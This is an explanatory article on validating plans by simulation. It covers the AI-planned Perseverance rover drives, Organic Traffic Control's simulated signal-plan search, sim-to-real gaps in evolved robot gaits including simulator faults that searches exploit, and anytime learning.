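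The boundaries of forbidden areas are drawn on a map, and the rover's position on that map becomes more uncertain the farther it drives. AutoNav allows for this by keeping the rover farther from those areas. On one drive in March 2022, the route led through a gap between two craters, with a keep-out zone on each side. After about 470 metres of driving over three days, the uncertainty was so large that no path through the gap was certain to miss both zones, so the rover stopped. The planners, who had expected this, used new images to locate the rover, and it then drove through safely.

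Stopping is a good fallback for a rover because a parked rover can usually wait for instructions, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and a spinning satellite keeps spinning. Drives also end when their allotted time runs out, even if everything is going well.

The rover then sends back images and telemetry, and an analyst on Earth decides whether it may drive again. According to Rankin and colleagues, the main questions are whether a fault or warning occurred, whether all the wheels are on the ground, and whether any hazard is visible nearby. In their 31-day campaign, the decision was "No-Go" once, after a previously unknown bug restarted the flight software in the middle of a drive. The rover lost four days of driving to the recovery. The checks on Earth had not caught the bug, even though JPL's simulator is based on the flight software.

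At the end of the same campaign, the team skipped this pause and extended the route on consecutive days without knowing where the previous day's drive had ended. The rover covered almost 700 metres this way over three days, relying heavily on AutoNav.

### The planned path and the path driven

NASA's map of the December 10 drive shows Claude's route in magenta and the rover's actual path in orange. NASA says the two match very closely but gives no figure for the distance between them. The drive took 2 hours and 35 minutes, according to NASA's *Perseverance Rover’s View of Crater Rim Drive*. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes an animation that lets planners replay the paths AutoNav considered at each moment and see why it chose one over another.

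The close match between the planned and driven routes is evidence that Claude's route was good, because AutoNav would have made larger detours if it had met many obstacles. It is much weaker evidence that the simulator was accurate. The rover steered towards Claude's waypoints and corrected its course along the way, so it would have stayed near the planned line even if the simulator had badly misjudged wheel slip or power use. A proper test would compare the simulated telemetry with the telemetry from Mars, but neither JPL nor Anthropic reports such a comparison in its announcement.

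Some of JPL's other predictions have better evidence to support them. Before the 2022 campaign, planners forecast that the rover would reach its destination in 22 drives, averaging 218 metres of progress each. It took 24 drives and averaged 201 metres, about 8% less. Rankin and colleagues attribute the difference to the software bug and a detour for a scientific measurement. But forecasting the pace of a month's driving is easier than predicting the outcome at one sand ripple.

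### How much two successes can prove

If every AI-planned drive had the same independent chance p of going badly wrong, the chance of two successes in a row would be (1 − p)². Two successes would happen a quarter of the time if half of all such drives failed, and about one time in twenty even if 78% failed. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, JPL would need about 300 drives without a failure.

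That calculation covers the whole operation, including the reviewers and AutoNav. The two drives provide even less evidence about the simulation check itself. If both plans were sound, a simulator that approved everything would have given the same result. Measuring the simulator's false acceptance rate requires plans that should fail, and there is no public sign that either of Claude's plans should have failed.

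The drives show that Claude could write commands that JPL's existing tools accepted and the rover could follow, with modest corrections. JPL's years of experience with human-written plans also give some reassurance, since a command that the flight software can't execute is faulty whoever wrote it. They give less reassurance about the choice of route, where Claude may make mistakes that human planners would not and that reviewers are not used to looking for.

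More drives would help, but NASA does not appear to have announced any further AI-planned ones. In August 2026, Brown still described the AI planning as two demonstrations, and Loupia (2026), in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, wrote that NASA was testing the tool. Perseverance passed the marathon distance of 42.2 kilometres in June, and the two December drives made up about 1% of that total. In October, NASA (2026) announced that the rover had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world.

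JPL could evaluate the check without waiting for new drives. Engineers could put deliberate errors into old plans and count how many the simulator catches. They could also simulate past drives using only the orbital maps, then compare the predicted tilt and wheel slip with what the rover recorded. The second test would show how often the maps missed something on the ground.

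## Traffic lights that simulate new signal plans while running

The Perseverance team has hours to prepare each plan, and people review the simulation before anything is sent to Mars. Traffic lights may need new timings every few minutes, which is too often for a person to approve each change. Organic Traffic Control, a system developed in Germany, therefore automates the simulation check. Prothmann's doctoral thesis of the same name (Karlsruhe, 2011) explains how it works.

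A signal plan sets the length of the cycle, in which every direction gets a green light at least once, and divides the cycle into phases. Many cities switch between a few fixed plans according to the time of day. This works poorly when traffic departs from its usual daily pattern. For example, traffic on a main road in Karlsruhe fell sharply on June 27, 2010, while Germany played England in the World Cup. Fixed plans also become outdated as traffic changes over the years.

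The system's name comes from Organic Computing, a research field that studies machines that adapt to conditions their designers did not foresee. The field's standard design, the *observer/controller architecture*, extends an existing system with an observer that measures what is happening and a controller that changes the settings in response. At a junction, the existing signal hardware keeps running the lights, and the candidate change is a new set of timings. Level 1 of the controller chooses among plans it already has, and level 2 searches for new ones in a simulator.

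### How level 1 chooses a plan

The observer uses detectors in the road to estimate the hourly traffic flow for each signal group, a set of lights that always change together. It averages over the last ten cycles, which smooths out random variation but makes it slow to detect a sudden rise in traffic.

Level 1 stores a list of rules. Each rule gives a range of flows for every signal group, a plan to use when all the flows are within range, and the predicted average delay per vehicle. If several rules fit the current traffic, level 1 uses the plan with the lowest predicted delay, giving more weight to rules whose predictions have been accurate. The plan then runs for at least two cycles before the observer reports the delay and level 1 corrects the prediction.

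The average delay is

D = (M₁·d₁ + … + Mₙ·dₙ) / (M₁ + … + Mₙ)

where Mᵢ is the flow through signal group i and dᵢ is its average delay. Suppose 900 vehicles an hour on a main road wait 10 seconds each and 100 on a side road wait 60. The average is 15 seconds. A plan that changes these waits to 8 and 75 seconds scores slightly better, at 14.7, although the side road is worse off. Engineers can give a signal group extra weight to prevent this. Pedestrians do not count towards the score at all, so their protection comes from minimum green times.

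Road detectors count vehicles but do not directly measure how long they wait, so the observer has to estimate the delay using a traffic model or, for fixed timings, Webster's formula, a standard approximation based on flows and green times. This could weaken the feedback, because if level 2 also scores its plans with Webster's formula, an error in the formula affects both the predicted delay and the estimated delay, much as Hitomi's monitor shared an error with its controller. Cameras or extra detectors that track the queues would provide a more independent check.

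### How level 2 finds a new plan

When no stored rule fits the traffic, level 2 starts a search. It uses an *evolution strategy*, an algorithm that repeatedly makes random variations of its best candidates and keeps those that score well. In the version Prothmann recommends for use with a traffic simulator, the search works as follows:

1. Create eight random signal plans and simulate each with the traffic flows just measured at the junction.
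2. Produce 24 new plans, each by mixing the timings of two existing plans and adding small random changes.
3. Simulate the new plans and keep the eight with the lowest average delay out of all 32.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search reaches its limit, then pass the best plan to level 1 with its predicted delay.

The simulator is AIMSUN, a commercial program that models each vehicle individually. Most runs cover 45 minutes of traffic, but those in the last round cover three hours, because by then the plans are so similar that short runs often rank them wrongly. A full search simulates about 390 hours of traffic. This would take about six minutes in light traffic, and longer in heavy traffic, at the speeds Prothmann measured on one core of a desktop processor. Webster's formula is much faster but only works for fixed timings, and it ranked about 22% of pairs of plans in the wrong order.

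Random variation in traffic can make the worse of two signal plans look better in simulation. Prothmann simulated the city's morning plan for a busy Hamburg junction and a variant that was one second slower on average. In overloaded traffic, when each plan was run once with different random arrivals, the slower plan came out ahead 29% of the time. Using the same arrivals for both plans reduced this to 8%, so the search uses the same random arrivals throughout. Prothmann also tried changing the arrivals during the search, in case fixed arrivals favoured plans that suited only them, but the winning plans were not clearly better when tested under other conditions. This test could not show whether the search was exploiting errors in the simulator itself, a problem better known from robotics.

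The search cannot produce a plan that breaks the basic timing rules. A traffic engineer fixes the minimum times and permitted phase changes in advance, and each candidate plan is a list of numbers that sets the cycle length, up to 120 seconds, and divides the green time left over. If a 90-second cycle has four phases that each need at least five seconds of green, and changing between phases takes 20 seconds in total, the candidate decides only how to share out the remaining 50 seconds. The signal hardware also keeps its own protection against conflicting green lights, so an inaccurate simulator can cause long queues but cannot give two crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time.

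### What the lights do while they wait

The junction cannot stop for several minutes while level 2 searches, so level 1 finds the rule whose plan was designed for the most similar traffic, copies that rule and widens the copy's range to include the current flows. Before using the plan, level 1 checks that the green times are long enough to serve the traffic in every signal group. If they are not, it tries the next most similar rule. If no stored plan has enough capacity, the lights use a default plan.

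This keeps the traffic moving, but the temporary plan has not passed a simulation check for the present traffic. Level 2 simulated it for different flows, and the capacity check is only a simple calculation. The plan may cause unnecessary delay, though it should keep queues from growing without limit if the flow measurements are right.

New rules also apply to traffic within a set margin of the flows that level 2 simulated. Prothmann recommends a margin of 60 vehicles per hour for each lane. In a six-hour test, reducing the margin from 60 to 40 cut the average delay only from 23.0 to 22.7 seconds but increased the number of searches from 53 to 85. A margin of 80 needed only 36 searches but raised the delay to 23.7 seconds.

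### Tests on two Hamburg junctions

Prothmann tested the system on models of two junctions in Hamburg, K7 and K3. K7 has three arms and seven signal groups for motor traffic, and K3 has four arms and ten such groups. The simulated traffic followed counts recorded every 15 minutes on a normal working day. The baseline was the city's own signal plans, one for the morning and one for the afternoon.

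Each test covered 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. on three consecutive days, and Prothmann repeated it ten times with different random arrivals. The system began the first day with no stored rules and kept what it had learned for the next two. The table shows how much the system reduced average delay compared with the city's plans.

| Junction | Method used to score new plans | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
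| K7 | Webster's formula | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| K7 | AIMSUN | 15.4% | 16.1% | 16.6% |
| K3 | Webster's formula | 20.9% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| K3 | AIMSUN | 20.8% | 21.1% | 23.2% |

With AIMSUN, level 2 ran an average of 145 searches at junction K3 on the first day, or one every five and a half minutes. Prothmann had to shorten the searches to keep them from queuing. The junction must have spent much of that day using temporary plans, yet delays fell by about a fifth. This is good evidence for keeping old rules in use while searching for new ones. By the third day, the number of searches had fallen to 33.

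The system did slightly worse than the city's plan at the start of K3's morning rush, when traffic rose faster than the observer's ten-cycle average. Sommer and Hähner tried to correct this by adding short-term forecasts (*Anticipatory Adaptation of Signalisation Based on Traffic Flow Forecasts*, 2016). Their version gives a forecast more weight when recent forecasts have been accurate and ignores it when they have been poor.

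The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the city's plan at K3. The real lights there can adjust some green times for passing vehicles, but the software needed to simulate this was not available, so Prothmann fixed those green times at their maximum. This affected at most four signal groups, and Prothmann expected it to make little difference.

### The street was also a simulation

The tests simulated the street in AIMSUN, the same simulator level 2 used to test its plans. Prothmann recognised that this might make the predictions too accurate, so the simulated street and level 2's simulations used different random arrivals, and level 2 received only the flows that detectors would have measured. The simulated street also kept running in real time during searches, so traffic could change before a result arrived.

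These precautions make the timing and measurements in the test more realistic, but the test still omits most of the reality gap. Simulated drivers on the "street" followed the same rules as those in the simulator, and Prothmann had not calibrated the models against the real junctions. If Hamburg's drivers react more slowly to a green light than AIMSUN assumes, or if delivery vans often block a lane, the tests could not show how much worse the chosen plans would perform. Sommer and Hähner's later test also used a simulated K3.

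The runs with Webster's formula are more informative about this because the formula differed from the model used for the simulated street. It often ranks plans in the wrong order, yet the reductions in delay were almost as large as with AIMSUN. This suggests that the system can tolerate a moderately inaccurate model. However, these runs still compare two models of traffic, and both could be wrong about the same things. Prothmann expected the savings to carry over to real streets, but testing this would have required help from a manufacturer of signal equipment.

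### What feedback can correct

Delays measured on the street can gradually correct a wrong prediction. Once level 1 has used a rule several times, each new measurement moves the rule's predicted delay one fifth of the way towards the measured delay. Suppose a rule predicts 20 seconds, but roadworks have raised the true delay to 40. Its prediction rises to 24 seconds after one trial, then to 27.2, 29.8 and 31.8. If another suitable rule predicts 30 seconds, level 1 will switch to it after four trials. With a 90-second cycle and two cycles per trial, the four trials take 12 minutes.

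This correction works only if level 1 has a better rule to switch to. Level 2 searches only when no existing rule fits the traffic, so if a single rule covers the present flows, level 1 will keep choosing it even after its score has fallen. The feedback corrects the rule's score but not the simulator, so the next search may repeat the mistake. Anytime learning, a related method from robotics, updates the simulator instead.

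Feedback also arrives too late to prevent harm from a plan's first use, because a new plan runs for at least two cycles, which can take four minutes, before the system scores it. If the simulator has overestimated the length of a turning lane, cars waiting to turn may block the lane beside it and eventually the previous junction. A better plan can clear the queue afterwards, but the drivers will already have been delayed. If an impatient driver runs a red light and hits someone, the score won't reflect the collision, because it measures only delay.

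The system can reasonably learn from its mistakes because most bad signal plans, unlike Hitomi's thruster table, waste only a few minutes. It relies on the engineer's fixed limits, rather than on learning, to guard against the rare plan that could cause serious harm.

### Recent simulators and a trial on real streets

Most of the recent work still takes place in simulators. *SimTIO* (2026) uses a language model to propose changes to traffic management and scores them in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. It keeps the existing arrangement if the available changes are unsafe or offer too little benefit. About 35% of the language model's simulated proposals were feasible and brought an improvement of at least 1%, compared with 34% of randomly chosen proposals and 39% of those from a simple heuristic. The simulation check therefore seems to matter more here than the source of the proposals.

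Small gains in such studies deserve caution. Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis (2026), in *sumoITScontrol*, warn that random differences between runs can be larger than the improvements researchers report, and that many studies run each simulation only once. More runs would not remove errors in the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) uses real hourly traffic counts from a junction in Kuwait but leaves several other simulator parameters at their default values. *InterSim* (2026) addresses part of this problem by letting people drive through digital twins of real junctions, so engineers can see how drivers respond to a new layout or signal timing before making the change on the road.

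iMOVE Australia's *AI Optimisation for Corridor Performance* (2026) describes a digital twin of 28 junctions in Melbourne, which researchers used to test measures that would have been too disruptive on the real roads. But some computer-optimised timings have reached the street. According to NLR's *Digital Twin Project Green Lights Traffic Congestion Improvements*, a US trial in June 2021 updated signals every five minutes and reduced delays by up to 32%.

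The Tees Valley in north-east England now has a digital twin that can change real traffic lights without human approval. Its software comes from Aimsun, which also makes the simulator used in Prothmann's tests. ERTICO's *Yunex Traffic delivers digital twin solution for Tees Valley with Aimsun* explains that the twin uses simulation to predict traffic conditions. When it detects a disruption at one of a few known trouble spots, it can activate a response that engineers have approved in advance, such as a different signal plan. This is more cautious than Organic Traffic Control, which creates new plans while the junction is running, but it also limits what the system can do. Only about one in ten detected incidents occurred at a place the twin could manage, according to Aimsun's *Award-winning Digital Twin Cuts Delays and Improves Bus Reliability for Tees Valley* (2025).

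The system intervened about 600 times between July and September 2025. Data from real buses showed that their average speed on affected stretches rose from 4.3 to 15.9 miles per hour within 15 minutes. It's unclear how much of the recovery was due to the new signals, because the system acts when buses are unusually slow, and many traffic jams clear without help.

Aimsun also reports that the interventions reduced average travel time by 13.7%. This figure comes from the digital twin, which estimated how traffic would have moved if the signals had not changed, though Highways News' *Tees Valley AI traffic twin helping to reduce delays* presents it simply as a reduction in delays. If the twin consistently overestimates travel times without an intervention, it will exaggerate the benefit of every intervention, and averaging over all 600 will not remove the error.

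Aimsun planned to follow this with a better test. For each suitable incident at a few locations, it would choose at random between the preferred response and a more conservative one, then compare bus speeds 15 minutes later. Because the choice would be random, the comparison would not depend on the twin's predictions.

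## Robot gaits that worked only in the simulator

To choose a signal plan, Organic Traffic Control simulates several hundred candidates and picks the best. If an error in the simulator favours one plan, that plan is more likely to be chosen. The Hamburg tests could not show how much this mattered, because the street was also simulated. Researchers who evolve gaits for walking robots can measure the effect by running the best gait on a real robot and seeing how far the robot walks.

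A gait is a pattern of leg movements. A program *evolves* a gait by searching for it, much as the traffic system searches for signal timings. The search usually takes thousands of trials, so most researchers run it in a simulator.

### How far the best gaits really walked

In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) used a small four-legged robot with eight motors and simulated it in Bullet, a general-purpose physics program. Each motor swung back and forth in a regular wave. Two numbers between 0 and 1 defined the gait, one for the angle around which the legs swung and one for the size of the swing. A gait's score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

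The researchers ran the search ten times. The best gait from each run covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator and 411 mm on the real robot. The simulated distances were all similar, with a standard deviation of 55 mm. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some of the gaits must have worked fairly well on the robot while others hardly moved it.

Two numbers describe every gait, so the researchers could map all the possibilities. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot and another 5,500 in the simulator. The simulator's map had four main peaks, where gaits covered long distances, but the real robot's map had only one. The good regions of the two maps overlapped in a small area around a single peak. Gaits in that area covered more than 900 mm both in the simulator and on the real robot, about as far as hand-tuned gaits, and looked much the same in both. The simulator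 was therefore accurate for some gaits and badly wrong for others, which its average accuracy would have hidden.

Mouret and colleagues attribute these failures to two well-known weaknesses of such simulators. The simulators model slipping feet poorly, so a gait that depends on how a foot slides will behave differently on a real floor. They are also less reliable for gaits that keep the robot close to falling over, because a small error can then greatly change the robot's later motion.

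### Predicting which gaits would transfer

The team's remedy, the *transferability approach*, uses a few real trials to learn where the simulator can be trusted:

1. The search keeps 40 gaits at a time and runs for 200 generations, scoring every gait in the simulator.
2. Every 20 generations, the real robot tries the gait that differs most from the others. The program records the mismatch between its real and simulated paths.
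3. The program uses these results to predict the mismatch for gaits that the robot has not tried. It compares gaits by three features of the simulated walk: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
4. The search favours gaits with a long simulated distance and a small predicted mismatch. At the end, the researchers take the gait that walks farthest in the simulator among those whose predicted mismatch is acceptable.

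The predicted mismatch for a new gait is a weighted average of the mismatches measured for tested gaits, with similar gaits counting for more. Suppose a new gait is at distance 1 from a tested gait with a mismatch of 0.1, and at distance 3 from another with a mismatch of 0.9. If each weight is one divided by the distance squared, the prediction is (0.1 + 0.9/9) / (1 + 1/9), or 0.18.

With about ten real trials, this method produced gaits that covered similar distances in the simulator and on the floor. They also carried the real robot farther than gaits from any other method the team tried. One alternative searched directly on the robot, with 20 trials. Another took the best gait from the simulator and improved it in ten small steps on the robot, which helped but still gave much worse results. The team also tried predicting the real distance from a few trials. They argue that a mismatch between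 the simulator and the robot is easier to predict because a simple sign can be enough, such as a simulated robot that bounces unrealistically high.

The method gave up some performance in exchange. The best possible gait in the simulator and the best in reality each covered about 1,500 mm, and the search found neither. The problem was also easy, with two parameters and many good solutions, so a more complicated robot might need far more than ten real trials.

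### Why the winning score is too high

A winning score would be too high on average even if the simulator's errors were purely random. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and each score has an independent error, as likely to be positive as negative. The candidate with the most favorable error then gets the top score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions of all kinds. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average amount by which the winner is overrated depends only on s and the number of candidates.

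| Number of candidates | Average overrating of the top scorer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5s |
| 100 | 2.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |

A rough calculation shows where these numbers come from. If errors are normally distributed, about one candidate in 100 will have an error above 2.3s, and about one in 1,000 will have an error above 3.1s. The averages are slightly higher because the largest error is sometimes well above these thresholds.

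Searching more candidates makes the winning score less trustworthy and weakens any simulation check that uses a fixed requirement. Suppose a gait must cover 900 mm, every candidate would really cover 800 mm, and the simulator's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 mm. A single candidate passes only if the simulator overestimates its distance by more than 100 mm, which happens 2.3% of the time. If a search tries 100 candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the top score averages 925 mm. The check is then nearly useless, even though the simulator and the requirement haven't changed.

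### Correcting the score

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest version, an engineer moves each score towards the average of all the candidates. Let m be that average and t the standard deviation of the candidates' true performance. If the true values and the errors are both normal, the best estimate for a candidate with score y is

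m + (y − m) · t² / (t² + s²)

In the example, m is 800 mm and t is zero, because all the candidates are equally good. The formula estimates 800 mm for every gait, which is correct. If the true distances instead have a standard deviation of 50 mm, equal to s, the formula halves each score's difference from the average. The top score among 100 candidates then averages 977 mm, which the formula corrects to 889 mm.

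The overrating in that case is about 89 mm, compared with 125 mm when the candidates are equally good. If t were 150 mm, the overrating would fall to 40 mm, because the winner would more often be chosen for being better. In a correction to some of their original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

The correction leaves the ranking unchanged when s is the same for every candidate, but it can change the ranking when the simulator is less reliable for some gaits than for others. Suppose again that m is 800 mm and t is 50 mm. A gait that keeps the robot close to falling scores 1,000 mm with an s of 100 mm, and a steadier one scores 950 mm with an s of 25 mm. Their corrected estimates are 840 and 920 mm, so the steadier gait ranks higher. The transferability approach leads to a similar choice by a different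 method.

It is hard to estimate s. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a neural network that simulates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network makes five predictions at once, and the spread between them is used to estimate the error. A larger spread usually meant a larger error, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one estimated standard deviation of the prediction. If the errors were normally distributed, an accurate estimate would have captured 68%, so the network's estimate of s was about 17 times too small. With s set to 3 mm instead of 50 mm, the formula would barely change a score. An engineer would need real trials, or at least independent data, to discover the underestimate.

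### Faults that a search exploits

The correction fails when a systematic fault in the simulator inflates some candidates' scores. If one such gait scored 5,000 mm in the earlier example, halving the gap between its score and the average would still leave an estimate of 2,900 mm, easily the highest.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects accounts of such cases from the researchers involved. In one, a team was evolving the bodies of soft robots. To save computing time, the simulator took larger time steps for robots made of fewer cells. The robots that evolved had only a few cells, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground between time steps without the simulator detecting a collision. The simulator then corrected the overlap by pushing the robot upwards, which added energy and made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.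 The team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator's time step was set.

In another case, from 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving a program to brake aircraft landing on a carrier without putting too much force on the aircraft or the pilot. Almost at once, the search produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. Some solutions created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and landings that would have been disastrous received full marks.

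The four-legged robot's failures look more like the result of systematic faults than bad luck, because the simulator overrated whole regions of neighbouring gaits. Random errors would have scattered overrated and underrated gaits across the map. A systematic fault also makes a long search riskier than random errors would. With random errors, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the average overrating only from 3.2s to 4.9s. With a fault, a longer search is more likely to reach the gaits whose scores the fault inflates, and the score can then jump by any amount.

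The same type of fault can also make a good controller fail. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a simulated robot that correctly placed a can in a basket. Within one time step, the simulator registered the can as inside the basket's wall, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The paper reports that such false rejections were frequent across more than ten robot policies. Its audit tool records every physics step, replays the episode exactly, and repeats it with one simulator setting changed. If the can stays in the basket after a change that should not matter, the simulator was probably at fault.

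Most new walking controllers are neural networks trained by *reinforcement learning*, a powerful search method that adjusts the network by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats training as a contest in which one side adjusts the policy to maximize the gap between its simulated and real performance, and the other adjusts the simulator to close it.

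A simpler defence is to forbid the actions that the simulator models badly. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) did this for a robotic fish. Its low-fidelity simulator left out the swirling water that matters in fast movements, and a policy with direct control of the tail commanded oscillations too rapid for the motor to reproduce. The researchers therefore limited the policy to moderate swimming motions, which the simulator modelled reasonably accurately. The limited policy worked on the real fish without further training. The limit also rules out any faster stroke that would have worked. The researchers never tried an unrestricted policy on the fish, so the experiment could not show that the limit was necessary.

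### Adding noise

Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz were already testing random noise as a remedy in 1990. In *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, they evolved rules for a simulated plane evading a missile. When every training run began with the missile at the same speed and distance, a plan could rely on timing alone, such as waiting three steps and then turning hard right. Such plans did much worse when the starting conditions varied, but plans trained with noisy sensors worked about as well when the noise was removed.

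Learning was slower with varied training, and the resulting plans were slightly less effective under the fixed conditions than plans trained only for those conditions. Grefenstette and colleagues still considered varied training much less risky than training in a simulator that was too regular. However, their "real world" was a second version of the same simulator, so they tested only the differences they had built in.

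In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) used the Khepera, a real two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They measured the noise in its sensors and motors, then evolved controllers with no noise, with the measured noise and with twice that amount. Each average in the table comes from five evolved controllers, which the researchers scored out of ten by their own judgement.

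| Task | Noise in the simulator | Quality of simulated behaviour | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Finding a lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Finding a lamp | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Finding a lamp | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

In a simulator without noise, one robot circled the arena forever by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, and it ran into things because its controller ignored the sensors on one side.

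Too much simulated noise caused a different problem. One controller drove forwards only when the light sensors on both sides gave high enough readings. When the robot faced the lamp, both readings were slightly too low, but in the simulator the extra noise kept pushing them over the threshold. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. This is evidence against the rule that a simulator should be noisier than reality. The averages are rough because there were only five controllers per setting and the marks were subjective, but this controller clearly depended on noise that the real robot didn't have.

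*The Indoor-Training Effect* (2025) found that learned policies sometimes did better in a noisy environment after training without noise than after training in that same noisy environment, probably because noise affects which situations a policy explores while it learns. The study compared simulated environments, so it does not show that noise-free training is safe for a physical robot.

### Randomising the simulator

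A more common remedy today is *domain randomisation*. Engineers vary properties such as mass, friction and delay between simulated runs, so a controller has to work across many versions of the robot.

In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) explain why the winning score is more trustworthy when each controller's score is averaged over n simulated versions with randomly drawn properties. On average, the winner's score is either accurate or too high, and the excess tends to shrink as n grows. In the gait example, if the errors are independent between versions, averaging over 25 versions cuts s from 50 to 10 mm. The best of 100 equally good candidates is then overrated by 25 mm instead of 125 mm, but this requires 25 times as much simulation.

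Muratore and colleagues turned this into a rule for when to stop training. They compared the controller with the best ones they could find for new sets of simulated versions of the machine, and stopped when its performance was close enough to theirs. Their controllers balanced a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart without further training on the real machines.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the gap between a controller's total loss and that of the best possible controller grows more slowly than the length of the task. A controller with memory can use the first few steps to work out which version of the system it is controlling. The guarantee holds only if the real system resembles the versions in the simulator. If every version has the collision fault that let the soft robots vibrate, varying the robots' weight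 and friction may leave the fault in place.

If the range of simulated versions is too wide, the controller becomes too conservative. Suppose the engineer of the dish antenna doesn't know the delay and varies it from zero to ten steps. The controller is then stable in every version only if its gain is below 0.15, so the engineer chooses 0.1. On the real dish, whose delay is one step, this gain takes 20 steps to bring the error below 0.1 degree, which fails the original requirement to be on target within ten steps. The old gain of 0.3 takes four steps.

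*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses real trials to find a better range, but this gives up some of the savings from training in a simulator. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, argues that real-world constraints can also stop a policy from exploring enough to learn well.

### A second simulator for the final check

A different simulator can check the winning gait after the search has finished. The winner's first score is too high because the search chose the gait for its high score. The second score played no part in that choice, so it will be right on average if the second simulator's errors are independent of the first's. In the example with 100 gaits that each really cover 800 mm, adding the second check lowers the chance that the winner passes from about 90% to about 2%.

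Singh trained walking policies inside versions of the neural-network simulator and tested them in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator. Every network that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. Singh also gave 18 copies of the original developers' network extra training on MuJoCo data. All 18 then predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed, whereas the original had produced policies that walked. Measuring a simulator's prediction errors is therefore a poor substitute for testing the controllers trained in it.

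Singh did not use a physical robot and built the MuJoCo model by hand, so some of the rejected policies might have worked on real hardware. A second simulator also takes work to set up. *Too Much of a Good Thing* points out that settings tuned to match a real robot in one simulator may not suit another, which tends to tie a team to the simulator it started with. If both simulators model slipping feet badly in the same way, a gait that exploits this will pass in both.

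The second check also weakens with repeated use. If engineers keep testing new winners until one passes, the check becomes part of the search. A gait that really covers 800 mm has a 2.3% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 20 such gaits passes is 37%. For a small walking robot, a ten-second trial on a real floor would be a better final check.

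## Machines that correct their simulator as they run

Trying a gait on a real floor can also reveal errors in the simulator, and some machines use such evidence to correct the simulator while they keep working. Organic Traffic Control corrects only the scores of its signal plans. An earlier method from the US Naval Research Laboratory, described in *An Approach to Anytime Learning* (Grefenstette and Ramsey, 1992), corrects the simulator itself. The method is named after anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and still return an answer, though a longer run gives a better one.

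### A simulator with adjustable parameters

Anytime learning runs two modules at the same time. The execution module controls the robot with its current strategy, while the learning module searches for better strategies in a simulator. The execution module adopts any strategy that beats the current one in the simulator. A monitor compares the simulator's assumptions with what the robot observes. If they no longer agree, the monitor changes the simulator's parameters, and the learning module restarts its search.

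In *Combining Experience with Quantitative Models*, Grefenstette and Ramsey divide the work of building the simulator between the designer and the robot. The designer supplies what engineers already know, such as the robot's weight and the characteristics of its sensors. The designer also decides which other features can vary, such as the friction of the floor or the speed of other robots, and gives each a plausible range. The robot learns the actual values from experience.

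The researchers tested the method on a game of cat and mouse. The cat had to stay within a set distance of a mouse that moved at random. If it came too close, the mouse ran off at high speed (Breitsameter, 2018, *Anytime Learning*). From time to time, the researchers made the mouse faster or changed how it turned.

In Ramsey and Grefenstette's *Case-Based Anytime Learning* (1994), the monitor takes the last 50 readings of the mouse's speed and uses standard statistical tests to compare their mean and variance with the simulator's. If either differs significantly, the monitor copies the measured values into the simulator. It does the same for the mouse's turns.

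With this rule, the monitor takes time to detect a change. Suppose the simulator assumes an average speed of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the mouse speeds up to 12. Chance alone can move the average of 50 readings by about 0.6, so the test will usually detect the change only when the average has risen to about 10.6, which takes about 15 readings at the new speed. The monitor then sets the simulator's average speed to 10.6, which is still too low, so it has to correct it again as more readings arrive, and each correction restarts the search.

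For comparison, the researchers switched off the monitor in an otherwise identical system, so its learning module practised against the original mouse for the whole experiment. According to Breitsameter's account of the 1992 results, the cat with the working monitor generally did better, except just after each change, when it had to start learning again.

Ramsey and Grefenstette reduced this loss by storing the best strategies for each situation. When the search restarts, half of its initial strategies come from up to five similar past situations, and a quarter come from the previous search. The rest are split equally between all-round strategies and nearly random ones. This version did significantly better than the system without a monitor, and it lost little time when a familiar situation returned.

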